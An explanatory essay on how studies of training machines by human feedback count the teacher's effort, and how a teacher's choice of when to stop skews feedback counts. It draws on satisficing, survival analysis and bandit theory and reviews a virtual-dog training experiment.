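# Measuring Feedback Efficiency When Human Teachers Decide That Training Is Finished

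## How people train machines by feedback, and how the effort is counted

Training by human feedback teaches a computer program or robot a task through a person's reactions to its behaviour. The person watches the machine, then rewards or corrects it, compares its attempts, or demonstrates the task, and a learning algorithm uses this feedback to change what the machine does. The person does not have to write code or define good behaviour in advance. The approach builds on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. Researchers have used human feedback to train game-playing programs, household and factory robots, and the language models behind chatbots.

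The person is the teacher and the machine is the learner. The learner's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy. Because human attention is limited, people who propose a new training method usually want to show that it requires less attention from the teacher. Feedback efficiency is how good a policy a method produces for a given amount of feedback, but papers often report only the amount.

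### One turn of the loop

An early and simple system of this kind is TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", which Knox and Stone (2009) describe in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. They built it so that people who could not program could train a software agent with two keyboard keys, one for approval and one for disapproval. One of their two test tasks was Tetris, where an action is the final placement of a falling piece. The game ran at less than one action per second, so the teacher had time to judge each placement.

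A turn of the loop goes as follows. The program lists the possible placements, and a model predicts how much approval the teacher would give to each. The program makes the placement with the highest prediction. The teacher sees where the piece lands and presses a key, or does nothing. After a key press, the program adjusts the model by this rule:

new weights = old weights + step size × (reward received − reward predicted) × features of the move

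The features are numbers that describe how the move changes the board. If the model predicted 0.2 and the teacher gave +1, the error is 0.8, and the prediction rises for that placement and for others like it. Since the policy is to choose the placement with the highest prediction, it has changed by the time the next piece falls. Punishment lowers the prediction for a bad placement until another placement has a higher one. Knox and Stone found that this gave the learner enough variety without random moves.

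The model does not change when the teacher presses no key. Knox and Stone designed it this way because a silent teacher may not be paying attention, or may have stopped because they are satisfied with the policy. The record of key presses looks the same in both cases.

In their other task, Mountain Car, a simulated car rocks back and forth between two hills until it has the momentum to reach the top. The car takes a new action about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge each one separately. The algorithm therefore spreads each key press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. A press covers roughly three actions, compared with one in Tetris.

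In Tetris, after two practice runs, teachers using TAMER trained agents to clear about 66 lines per game by the third game. The next-fastest method in Knox and Stone's comparison needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. Other methods, which search directly for a good policy without a teacher, cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games. TAMER learned very quickly, but its final policy was weak compared with theirs. Any ranking of the two approaches therefore depends on whether the criterion is speed or final policy quality, meaning how well the policy performs in a test after training has stopped.

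### What the teacher can give

Teaching by reward and punishment requires the least of the teacher, who only has to recognise good behaviour. The teacher can rate behaviour as good or bad, or give it a number on a scale. However, a rating of "bad" doesn't show what would have been better.

Teachers can also suggest actions. In the usual form, the teacher names the action they believe is best and the learner carries it out. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) call this action advice in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. It requires the teacher to know the best action. *CueLearner* (2025) describes a less demanding version in which the teacher picks from a short menu of ways to improve on what the learner did.

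In a correction, the robot performs a whole movement and the teacher changes it into a better one, typically by pushing the arm. The method in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) also lets the teacher move something in the scene instead of the robot. In a demonstration, the teacher performs the task from start to finish, by remote control or by guiding the robot's limbs. Some tasks are too hard for many teachers to demonstrate. Knox and Stone point out that flying a helicopter takes an expert, while many more people can tell whether a flight went well.

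Comparisons rest on the same ability to judge without performing. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which behaviour was better. The answers train a second model, which predicts reward. If R1 and R2 are the predicted rewards summed over the two clips, the model gives the probability that a person prefers the first as

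exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

and training adjusts the predictions until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Ordinary reinforcement learning then improves the policy against the predicted reward, while further comparisons keep coming in. The teacher's answers thus reach the policy at one remove, and a few hundred of them can steer a very large amount of practice.

### Why feedback is costly

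Christiano and colleagues needed that indirect route because their learners required hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could score. Their contractors gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of it.

For language models, the cost of feedback is counted in money. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes spending hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars to get the most out of human data. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate $1.30 to $1.55 for one human-labelled comparison, against one or two cents for a comparison that language models both write and label. The human figure is rough because it comes from one earlier project's payments to crowdworkers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) estimates 10 to 70 cents a pair, with annotators taking from ten seconds to five minutes on each.

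Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, worked with ten adults with paralysis and set a strict 30-minute limit because a long run of comparisons is physically exhausting for them.

### What studies count

The common units are these:

- Feedback queries: each request for a judgement, or each judgement that a teacher volunteers.
- Responses: the answers that training actually uses. Christiano and colleagues let contractors mark two clips as impossible to compare, and then left that pair out of the data, so their queries can outnumber their responses.
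- Learner steps: single actions by the learner.
- Episodes: complete attempts at the task, such as one game of Tetris.
- Minutes of the teacher's time.

Steps and episodes measure the learner's experience, so they are a poor measure of the teacher's effort when the learner can practise overnight without the teacher. Some studies also report monetary cost or a workload score from a questionnaire. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) reviewed twenty publications on robots that learn from people and found that the most common measure of feedback was the total number of data points, used in eight of the twenty.

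The number of comparisons is a poor measure of the time people spend. Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work with whole trajectories, yet used less than ten times the human time, because their clips were so short. Their contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. Participants in the study by Shankar and colleagues made about 41 comparisons in half an hour, or about 44 seconds each, roughly ten times as long.

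Time is an imperfect measure of effort too. Shankar and colleagues also tried a questionnaire, which took a little over four minutes, and free comments in ordinary language, which took a little over six. Participants rated the comments as less demanding, mentally and physically, even though they took longer. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) found a large difference in physical demand between answering comparisons and guiding a robot arm by hand, but no significant difference in overall workload. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) defines the ease of giving feedback by both cognitive effort and time. That seems right, but it leaves open how to combine the two.

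One way to add up different kinds of feedback is to weight each by the effort it takes. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2022), in *INQUIRE*, assigned 20 points to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a comparison and 5 to a good-or-bad reward, so a demonstration counts as two comparisons. In *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025), teaching a skill by demonstration counts as anywhere from two and a half comparisons for an experienced teacher to ten for a novice. Both sets of weights are assumptions for simulated tests, and neither comes from timing the teachers in those tests.

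A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of unit matters. Two methods teach a robot to load a dishwasher, and both produce a policy that places 90% of plates correctly. Method A uses demonstrations that take 90 seconds each, while Method B uses comparisons that take five seconds each, some of which the teacher finds impossible to make.

| Unit | Method A | Method B | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
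| Feedback queries | 10 | 120 | A |
| Responses used | 10 | 100 | A |
| Learner episodes | 50 | 400 | A |
| Teacher's minutes | 15 | 10 | B |

A paper that counted queries would report that A is twelve times as efficient as B, but a teacher short of time would choose B, because A takes 50% longer. Weighting the queries by type does not settle the choice either. On the scale of Fitzgerald and colleagues, A totals 200 points and B 1,200, and A's total stays slightly lower even if one demonstration counts as much as ten comparisons.

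The value of a given kind of response also changes during a session. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) reports that, in small simulated grid worlds, demonstrations provided a lot of information at first but soon added little, while comparisons provided information more slowly but ended up providing more in total. An exchange rate between kinds of feedback that is fair for the first five responses may therefore be very inaccurate for the fiftieth.

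### Three ways to end a session

The dishwasher example assumed equal final quality. Real studies need a criterion for when training stops, and that criterion determines which quantities can differ between methods.

Under a fixed budget, every teacher gives the same number of responses or the same amount of time, while final policy quality and any unit of effort the researchers did not fix can vary. Knox and Stone gave each Mountain Car teacher three runs of twenty episodes but did not fix the number of key presses. In the user study of *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), each participant supplied ten successful demonstrations, and the researchers recorded how many minutes and failed attempts this took. Coroiu and colleagues instead capped sessions at fifteen minutes. People prompted by the system gave about nine responses on average, compared with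 about five from people who chose when to give feedback.

Under a fixed criterion, training ends, or is scored, when the policy reaches a set measured quality. A low feedback count then means that a method needed little feedback to reach the same quality as the others. Theoretical work often uses this kind of criterion. Kong and Yang's *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023) proves an upper limit on the number of queries its algorithm needs before the policy comes within a chosen distance of the best possible one. In an experiment with people, using a fixed criterion requires a way to measure quality during training, and some learners may never reach the set level.

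The remaining option is teacher-determined stopping, in which training ends when the teacher says so, and feedback, time and final quality all vary at once. The Tetris half of the TAMER study worked like this in practice. Most teachers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, and Knox and Stone give two explanations. In one, the agent had reached satisfactory performance. In the other, the teachers did not think they could train it to play any better. Either situation can produce the same feedback count. Because the teachers stopped early, Knox and Stone had to rely on a longer training run by one of themselves to argue that TAMER does not get worse after reaching its peak, as several earlier Tetris programs had.

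When the teacher, rather than the researchers or a measured standard, decides when training ends, the amount of feedback is an outcome of the study, just as final quality is. Suppose teachers stop after 40 responses on average with one method and after 80 with another. The first method may have learned twice as fast. Its learner may instead have looked finished sooner, perhaps because it behaved well in the few situations the teacher watched, or its teachers may have become bored or given up. (The next section gives a formal model of this.) Testing the final policies separates some of these cases. If the 40-response policy loads nine plates in ten correctly and the 80-response policy does no better, the first method is plausibly more efficient. If the 40-response policy loads only three in ten correctly, its teachers stopped too early, and the difference of 40 responses is no evidence that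 the method learns fast.

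## What a feedback count means when the teacher chooses the end

A small model of the teacher's decision shows how the same count can arise in different ways. Let q(n) be the quality of the policy after n responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a robot that loads a dishwasher, this could be the share of plates it places correctly. The teacher does not know q(n), but has an impression of it, the perceived quality p(n), from the behaviour they have watched. The teacher also has an acceptance level, the perceived quality at which they would call the robot trained. Each response takes some effort, and later responses take more.

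The teacher stops as soon as one of these conditions holds:

- Acceptance: p(n) has reached the acceptance level.
- Hopelessness: p(n) has stopped rising, and the teacher does not believe that more feedback will help.
- Effort: the teacher still expects progress, but the next response would cost more effort than the expected gain is worth to them.

The true quality q(n) is not in any of these conditions, so it affects the stopping point only through what the teacher sees. Two teachers who watch the same learner can stop at different counts because one is less demanding or less patient. In the TAMER study, the two explanations for why teachers stopped early in Tetris correspond to acceptance and hopelessness.

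### Stopping at good enough

The acceptance condition follows an idea from economics. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon proposed that a person divides the possible outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, with the line at their "aspiration level", then looks at the options one by one and takes the first that they judge satisfactory. He soon named this satisficing, as opposed to optimising. It was simpler than the procedure in the standard theory of the 1950s, in which people work out the value of every option and choose the best. Simon saw no evidence that people do this, or could do it, when a choice is at all complex.

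Someone selling a house, for example, might regard $15,000 as acceptable. Offers come in one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. In Simon's analysis, the ideal acceptance price for each day equals the amount the seller can expect to get by keeping the house that day and setting the best possible prices afterwards. The seller needs almost complete information about the probabilities of future offers to calculate it. A seller without this information will start with a high price, watch the offers, and adjust the price until an offer meets it.

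A teacher is in a similar position, judging policies instead of offers. After each response the learner has a slightly different policy, and the teacher either accepts it or continues. Unlike the seller, who knows exactly how much a buyer is offering, the teacher has to estimate how good the policy is from a sample of its behaviour. Satisficing means accepting the first option that seems satisfactory, so a teacher who overestimates a policy can accept one that falls short of their own standard.

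The acceptance level can also move during a session. Simon suggested that aspirations rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. Psychologists have built similar models of how long people work on a problem. *Metacognitive Effort Regulation across Cultures* (Ackerman, Binah-Pollak and Lauterman, 2023) describes an older family of models in which people set a goal and work until they judge that they have reached it. These models do not explain why people who have thought for a long time often give answers in which they have little confidence. In the later Diminishing Criterion Model, people lower their goal as time passes and limit their effort to the time they think is reasonable. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* (2018) includes a formal version for choices between two options, in which people require less confidence the longer they deliberate.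 They do not need to know in detail what else they could have gained with the time.

The effort condition is probably too neat, because it does require something like that knowledge. Few teachers could compare the effort of a 66th response with the improvement it would bring. Simon's central argument was that people generally lack this kind of knowledge. A teacher more likely has a rough limit, such as half an hour, and becomes less demanding as it approaches.

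Learners also find it hard to recognise when a task is hopeless. Macchione and Coldren (2026), in *Individual Differences in Learning and Cessation Predict Academic Performance*, gave 183 undergraduates puzzles in which they had to work out which feature of a pair of shapes earned a reward. The students could quit each puzzle at any point, up to a maximum of 64 trials. On one puzzle, which had no solution, their performance stopped changing after a median of 9 trials, but they carried on for a median of 47 more. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they asked for as many correct answers in a row as possible, and the point at which performance "stopped changing" depends on a cut-off that the researchers chose. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (2023) reports the opposite mistake: learners often stop studying too early, partly because they do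 not notice that they could learn more by continuing. Both sources concern people's own learning, and someone who teaches a machine has even less direct access to what the learner knows.

### Three methods and their counts

Suppose that Methods A and B learn at the same rate, with diminishing returns:

q(n) = 1 − exp(−n/40)

Quality is 0.63 after 40 responses and 0.86 after 80. The teachers accept a policy when its perceived quality reaches 0.80.

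B's teacher sees the policy accurately, so p(n) = q(n). Solving 1 − exp(−n/40) = 0.80 gives n = 40 × ln 5, or about 64.4. The teacher stops after 65 responses, when quality is 0.80.

A's policy looks 0.15 better to the teacher than it is, so p(n) = q(n) + 0.15. Perhaps the robot moves smoothly, or the teacher has mostly watched it handle easy plates. The teacher stops after 42 responses, when perceived quality reaches 0.80 but true quality is only 0.65. A appears to need 35% less feedback, but it learns no faster. If A's teacher had continued to 65 responses, the two policies would have been equally good.

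Method C learns half as fast, with q(n) = 1 − exp(−n/80). Its teacher gets tired and leaves when the quality is 0.39, after 40 responses, which is the lowest count of the three.

| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for stopping | Looked good enough | Was good enough | Fatigue |
| Responses at the stop | 42 | 65 | 40 |
| Quality at the stop | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Quality after 40 responses | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
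| Responses needed for quality 0.80 | 65 | 65 | 129 |

C ranks first and B last by feedback count when the teacher stops. If A, B and C are instead compared after 40 responses each, or at the same target of 0.80, A and B are equal and C is clearly worst.

*COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), a guide to comparing numerical optimization programs, describes these two measurements as cuts through a graph of quality against effort. A fixed budget is a vertical line, and the researcher reads off the quality at which each curve crosses it. A fixed target is a horizontal line, and the researcher reads off the effort. Hansen and colleagues prefer the fixed target because it supports statements such as "twice as fast", whereas a quality score twice as good has no general meaning. When the teacher decides when to stop, the researcher gets one point from each curve, and these points need not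 lie on the same vertical or horizontal line.

Dividing quality by the number of responses does not solve the problem. A gains 0.0155 per response and B gains 0.0124, so A still looks 25% more efficient. The first responses bring the largest gains on a curve like this, so stopping early raises the average. A teacher who abandoned the slow Method C after one response would score about the same as B. Ackerman and colleagues found a related pattern among adults solving shape puzzles. Their Chinese participants spent the most time and had the highest success rate, but solved the fewest puzzles correctly per minute.

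A misjudgement can also make a method look less efficient. If a learner seems 0.15 worse than it is, perhaps because it moves awkwardly, its teacher continues to 120 responses and ends with a quality of 0.95. Underestimating quality by 0.15 adds 55 responses, while overestimating it by the same amount avoids only 23, because the learning curve flattens as quality rises. If the learner seems 0.20 worse than it is, perceived quality never quite reaches 0.80, and the teacher will stop only because of hopelessness or effort.

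A falling acceptance level also hides slow learning. If C's teacher does not get tired, but sees how slowly the robot improves and gradually comes to accept 0.55 as good enough, teaching ends after 64 responses, one fewer than with B. The teacher's impression is accurate and their satisfaction is sincere, but the count does not show that C needs twice as much feedback as B to reach any given quality.

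Medicine has a close parallel in studies of "drug survival", the time a patient stays on a treatment. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* (Barenbrug, Godding and colleagues, 2026) explains that patients may stop a drug because their disease has gone into remission, because the drug does not work, or because of side effects. If researchers combine these reasons, it is difficult to know whether a longer time on the drug is good or bad, so the paper strongly recommends analyzing each reason separately. Similarly, "the teacher stopped after 40 responses" is hard to interpret unless the study also records why.

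### Sessions that end before the criterion

Some researchers test the policy as it learns and report "steps to criterion", the number of responses needed to reach a set quality. This is a comparison at a fixed criterion only if every session reaches that quality.

Suppose twenty people teach a robot by corrections and twenty others by comparisons. All the correction sessions reach the criterion, after an average of 70 responses. Only eight comparison sessions reach it, after an average of 45, and the other twelve teachers give up after an average of 60. If the researchers average only the sessions that reached the criterion, comparisons seem to need 36% less feedback, but that average leaves out the twelve people for whom comparisons worked worst.

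This bias exaggerates efficiency most for the methods that people abandon soonest. If nobody is willing to give more than 60 responses, the average across successful sessions cannot exceed 60, however slowly the method learns.

Hansen and colleagues face the same difficulty with programs that never reach their target, for which they know only a lower limit on the running time. They add the effort of failed runs to that of successful ones, as if someone kept restarting the program until it succeeded. In the example, there are 1.5 failures for every success, so one success with comparisons takes 45 + 1.5 × 60 = 135 responses, almost twice as many as with corrections. This calculation assumes that failure is random and equally likely each time a new teacher starts with an untrained robot. If comparisons never work for certain tasks or people, restarting will not help in those cases.

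A more careful researcher might keep the twelve failed sessions and treat them as censored. Censoring means that observation ended before the event of interest, so the researcher knows only that the event would have come later. If a teacher in one of these sessions quit after 60 responses, 60 is the exact number the teacher gave, but reaching the criterion would have taken more.

Medical researchers often analyse censored data with Kaplan–Meier curves, which estimate the proportion of people who have not yet had the event at each point in time. The method includes each person until they leave the study, then assumes they would have had the same chance of the event as the people who remain. Statisticians call this assumption noninformative censoring. Barenbrug and colleagues give an example where it fails because patients who respond poorly to a drug are more likely both to stop taking it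 and to move to another hospital and disappear from the data.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate is reliable only if quitting is unrelated to how quickly a robot learns, and in teaching this assumption can fail badly. Suppose that ten of twenty robots reach the criterion at 60 responses. The other ten would need 150, but their teachers become discouraged and quit at 50. Only the first ten robots remain at 60 responses, and all of them meet the criterion. The estimate is therefore that every robot reaches the criterion by 60 responses, when only half would.

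Satisfied teachers can bias the estimate in the other direction. If teachers whose robots learn fastest stop just short of the measured criterion, the slower learners remain in the estimate and the method looks slower than it is. Discouragement and satisfaction may both occur in the same study, and researchers cannot tell from the number of early exits which had the greater effect.

*Survival Analysis Part IV* (2003) warns that informative censoring, in which the reason for leaving relates to the outcome, is difficult to identify and its effect is difficult to assess. One simple check is to repeat the analysis with best-case and worst-case assumptions about the people who left. This works best when few people left, which is also when the bias is small. Barenbrug and colleagues describe a more elaborate correction that gives extra weight to people who stayed although their characteristics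 made them likely to leave. It can only correct for characteristics the researchers measured. In a teaching study, the most important characteristic is the teacher's current impression of the policy, which is missing unless someone asked for it during the session.

### Stopping in bandit theory

Computer scientists have studied a simpler stopping problem in detail. In a bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms. Each choice gives a random reward, and the program has to find the arm with the highest average reward.

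Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification*, describe the two standard versions. In the fixed-budget version, the program gets a set number of pulls and then names an arm. Researchers judge it by how likely it is to name the wrong one. In the fixed-confidence version, the program gets a permitted error rate, δ, and decides for itself when to stop. Researchers judge it by how soon it stops, provided that it meets this guarantee:

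P(the program stops and names the wrong arm) ≤ δ

The fixed-confidence program decides when to stop, as the teacher does, but it may stop only when it can meet the guarantee. A program that always stopped after one pull would have the lowest possible count, but it would be wrong too often to meet the guarantee. A teacher can end training without meeting any such guarantee, and Method C got the lowest count in the example because its training stopped with a poor policy.

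Balagopalan and colleagues also show how to turn a fixed-confidence program into a fixed-budget one by dividing the budget into stages and running the program once in each. The first run must meet an extremely low error rate, and later runs are allowed higher ones so that they can finish sooner. If a run uses up its share of the budget, the method stops it without taking an answer. The final answer comes from the first run that finishes by its own rule. In a simplified version of the proof, the total error is the chance of finishing with the wrong arm plus the chance of not finishing and so not returning the right one. An unfinished run can therefore add to the error, whereas in a study that compares only feedback counts, a method looks more efficient when its teacher leaves early.

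The conversion needs more pulls than the original program, but only by logarithmic factors, which grow slowly as the problem gets harder. Still, the two versions are not equivalent. For fixed confidence, when the permitted error is very small, theorists know the minimum average number of pulls for each problem, and one algorithm achieves it on all of them. Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, proves that for a broad family of reward distributions, no single algorithm is optimal on every fixed-budget problem with three or more arms.

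The proof compares each algorithm with an ideal strategy that knows the averages in advance and divides its pulls between the arms in the best fixed proportions. As the budget grows, the chance of error shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on the strategy and the problem. For any algorithm that eventually finds the best arm on every problem, Goldberger shows that there is a problem on which its rate is at most

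1 / (1 + ln(K)/8)

of the ideal, where K is the number of arms. This is about 88% for three arms and 78% for ten. An algorithm that performs very well on one problem can therefore fall short on another, even with an exact budget and no human involved. A ranking of teaching methods from one task and one budget deserves at least as much caution. Teaching is also less orderly than a bandit problem, in which an arm's average reward stays the same however often the program pulls it. Feedback changes the policy, and the teacher's patience and standards change as well.

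### When the teacher's satisfaction is the goal

There is a good case against treating q(n) as separate from the teacher's opinion, as the argument so far has done. In many uses of human feedback, only the teacher can define the task. If someone trains a robot to tidy their own living room, the room is tidy when they are happy with it. A researcher who tells them that the policy really scores only 0.65 is replacing their goal with the researcher's own. On this view, A's teacher got what they wanted after 42 responses and B's teacher after 65, so A did need 35% less feedback.

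Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, start from a similar position. They define the best way of learning from human reward as the one that produces the best performance "as judged by the trainer", and the trainer determines the objective. In their experiments, however, they told trainers which task to teach.

Strong evidence for the view comes from musicians. Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011), in *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning*, studied people who used the Wekinator, a program that turns gestures into sounds or labels. The user demonstrates gestures, the program learns from them, and the user tries out the result and adds or changes examples. One participant, a professional cellist, trained a sensor-equipped bow to recognise different bowing movements. She rated each version from 1 to 10 after trying it. The researchers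 later compared her ratings with cross-validation accuracy, a standard measure obtained by repeatedly training on part of the examples and testing on the rest.

In four of the six tasks that could be compared, cross-validation scores correlated negatively with the cellist's ratings (between −0.44 and −0.74), so the versions that scored higher tended to be the ones she liked less. Her ratings were the better guide. In one case, an early set of examples mislabeled every instance of one bow position. The program could learn these examples easily and score well, but the result was useless. Cross-validation could not detect the error because its test examples had the same wrong labels. The cellist found it by playing, corrected the examples, and eventually had a version she rated 10.

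Goals also changed during teaching. In another part of the research, 12 of the 21 students changed their minds about which gestures to use, either because the program could not learn the original ones or because it did something useful that they had not expected. Some users practised the gestures that worked best. Errors on a gesture did not matter to users who never planned to make it in performance. A test fixed at the start would have penalised such errors and measured progress towards goals that people had abandoned. Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton (2018), in *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems*, likewise stress that the person and the system adapt to each other, and argue for studying usefulness to people alongside the algorithm's behaviour.

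These findings are a good reason not to override the teacher's judgment on the basis of a convenient score, but they are weaker evidence that the teacher's judgment is enough. The correlations come from one musician and a small number of versions per task, and two of the six were strongly positive. The cellist also tested each version by playing new strokes, which gave her information that cross-validation on the old examples could not. A teacher who has only watched the robot handle a few plates has much less information to judge by.

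A teacher who is satisfied with the behaviour they have seen may not be satisfied with the policy's behaviour in new situations. To test this without imposing an outside goal, a researcher can wait until the teacher ends training, show them how the policy behaves in situations that did not come up but in which they intend to use it, and ask again whether they are satisfied. If the teacher still approves, the low feedback count reflects real efficiency. If they object, they stopped too early by their own standard.

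If the teacher watched A's robot load only the kinds of dishes that will make up 40% of its work, and it placed 80% of them correctly, then a quality of 0.65 over all its work means that it places only 55% of the other dishes correctly. If the teacher will never ask it to load the other dishes, they do not belong in q(n), the quality is 0.80, and A's saving is real. If the robot will have to load them, the teacher judged it on the part of the job that it did best. The teacher's plans determine which situations count, but they do not show how the robot behaves in those situations.

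The musicians Fiebrink and colleagues studied were training instruments for their own use, but they too needed those instruments to behave reliably in new situations. Lighting, camera positions and sensor settings vary between performances, and no one repeats a gesture exactly. Some composers enjoyed unexpected sounds from gestures outside the training examples, but they still had to try those gestures to find out whether they liked the results.

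Even if satisfaction is the right outcome, not every low count shows efficient training. C's teacher left because of fatigue and never approved the policy. In the variant where their acceptance level fell to 0.55, they approved it, but only after slow progress had lowered their expectations. B's teacher would have rejected the same robot, and C's teacher might too after watching B's robot load a dishwasher.

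## User studies in which the teacher ended the training

Between 2006 and 2021, several research groups ran experiments in which the teacher decided when training ended. Two 2026 studies, one by Coroiu and colleagues and one by Shankar and colleagues, set time limits instead. The teachers received similar instructions, but the researchers measured different things. Some checked how good the final policy was. Others mainly recorded how much feedback the teachers gave, and one group treated more feedback as a better result.

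### Training a virtual dog

*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) describes two experiments in which volunteers trained an animated dog to chase rats away from a corn field. Every two seconds a rat came in from one of twelve points, three along each edge of the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The teacher could reward or punish the dog from the keyboard, or do nothing. The learning algorithm had no information about the layout of the screen, so a dog that had learned to run left for one rat still had to learn to run left for a rat that appeared slightly higher up.

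The quality of the dog's policy is easy to measure in this simple task because each of the twelve points has one correct direction. The researchers could score the policy after every action by comparing it with the correct directions, but the volunteers did not see the score. A policy with nine correct directions scores 75%, and a dog that chose at random would get about three right.

The teachers decided when to stop. Their instructions were to do so when they felt that the dog had learned the task well enough or would not be able to learn any more. These reasons match the acceptance and hopelessness conditions in the model of the teacher's decision, and the teachers pressed the same button for either one.

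Some volunteers were students in a game-design class, who received course credit. Others came from a computer science mailing list and two online communities for dog trainers, as Loftin, Peng and colleagues explain in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015), a longer account of the same experiments. Each new dog started with no training, and the algorithm controlling it changed between sessions in random order.

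Two of the four algorithms treat feedback as a number, +1 for a reward and −1 for a punishment. For each rat position, the dog runs in the direction with the highest average feedback so far. One of the two, M−0, ignores actions that get no feedback, much as TAMER does, while the other, M+0, counts them as zero.

The other two treat feedback as evidence about which direction the teacher has in mind. SABL, short for Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning, begins by giving each direction a probability of 25%. After each action it updates all four by this rule, then rescales them to add up to 100%:

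new probability = old probability × chance of this feedback if that direction were correct

Suppose the algorithm assumes that teachers misjudge 20% of actions and give no feedback on 10%. The dog runs left and gets a reward. The chance of a reward is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 if left is correct and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 if it is wrong, so the probability of left rises from 25% to 57%. A punishment would have cut it to 8%. Silence would have left it at 25%, because this version of SABL assumes that teachers are equally likely to stay silent after right and wrong moves.

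In 125 of the volunteers' 227 sessions, however, the teachers usually rewarded correct moves and ignored mistakes, which is how many people train real dogs. In another 93, they usually responded to both. I-SABL (Inferring SABL) therefore uses the session itself to estimate how often the teacher stays silent after each kind of move. If a teacher ignores 10% of the moves they think are right and 90% of those they think are wrong, silence after a run to the left lowers the probability that left is correct from 25% to about 10%. I-SABL can thus learn from actions that receive no feedback, which SABL and M−0 discard.

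Loftin and colleagues recorded how many actions the dog took before its policy was 50%, 75% and 100% correct, and before the teacher ended the session. The main results were:

| Study | Algorithm | Actions before the teacher stopped | Sessions that reached a fully correct policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SABL | Significantly fewer than both rivals | 53% |
| First | M−0 | More | 17% |
| First | M+0 | More | 19% |
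| Second | I-SABL | Significantly fewer than SABL | 50% |
| Second | SABL | More | 23% |

In the first study, SABL's teachers stopped sooner, and their dogs reached a fully correct policy about three times as often. SABL did better on both effort and quality, so its lead does not depend on how the two are weighted. The same is true of I-SABL in the second study.

The number of actions before the teacher stopped could not alone have shown this. If the percentages for SABL and M−0 had been swapped but every teacher had stopped when they did, SABL would still have had the lowest count.

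The two measures can also be combined by dividing the average number of actions per session by the share of sessions that succeeded. This gives the number of actions spent per fully correct dog, including those in failed sessions, just as Hansen and colleagues add the effort of failed runs to that of successful ones. SABL's figure was less than 32% of M−0's, since the difference in success rates alone would reduce it to 32% (17 divided by 53) and SABL's sessions were also shorter. By the same calculation, I-SABL needed less than 46% as many actions as SABL per fully correct dog in the second study.

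SABL's success rate fell from 53% in the first study to 23% in the second, although the algorithm and the task stayed the same. Loftin and colleagues attribute its slower learning in the second study to the teachers. Only four of them had no experience of training dogs, and experienced dog trainers were more likely to ignore mistakes, which gave SABL less to learn from. Feedback counts and success rates therefore depend on the teachers as well as the method. For the same reason, I-SABL's 50% is not comparable with the 17% and 19% of the numerical methods, which were tested only in the first study.

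Even with the best algorithm, about half the sessions ended without the dog ever having a fully correct policy. Some teachers probably believed the dog had finished. If the rats came from random points, it would take about 37 rats, on average, to cover every point, so a teacher who stopped after a minute might never have seen the dog's remaining mistake. Other teachers probably gave up. Loftin and colleagues asked after each session how people had used reward and punishment, but did not ask directly why they had stopped. The percentages also don't distinguish a dog that was wrong about one point from a dog that was wrong about six, so the average accuracy when teachers stopped would have been more informative.

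### Which sessions the dog studies counted

Loftin, Peng and colleagues kept a session only if the teacher pressed the button to say that training was complete, according to their 2014 companion paper, *Learning Something from Nothing*. In the first study, 71 of the 126 participants did this for at least one dog, and in the second, 26 of 43 did. (These add up to 97 people, though the 2015 article also gives a total of 105.) Some of the others may have left during the tutorial. Some may have abandoned a dog that would not learn, in which case the worst sessions are missing from the results. The papers do not report how many unfinished sessions each algorithm had, so it is hard to know which algorithm benefited from leaving them out.

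It is also unclear which sessions the averages for the accuracy levels include. A dog that never became fully correct has no "number of actions to reach 100%". If Loftin and colleagues averaged only the successful sessions, as seems most likely, the figure for SABL in the first study covers about half of its sessions, and the figure for M−0 covers about a sixth. The percentages and the stopping counts are more reliable because every session the researchers kept has a final policy and a stopping point.

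The significance tests also call for some caution because they are designed for independent observations, but the 71 people in the first study supplied 144 sessions and the 26 in the second supplied 83. A patient teacher is likely to be patient with every dog, so several sessions from one person carry less information than the same number from different people. This probably matters little for the large gap between 53% and 17%, but it could matter for the smaller differences.

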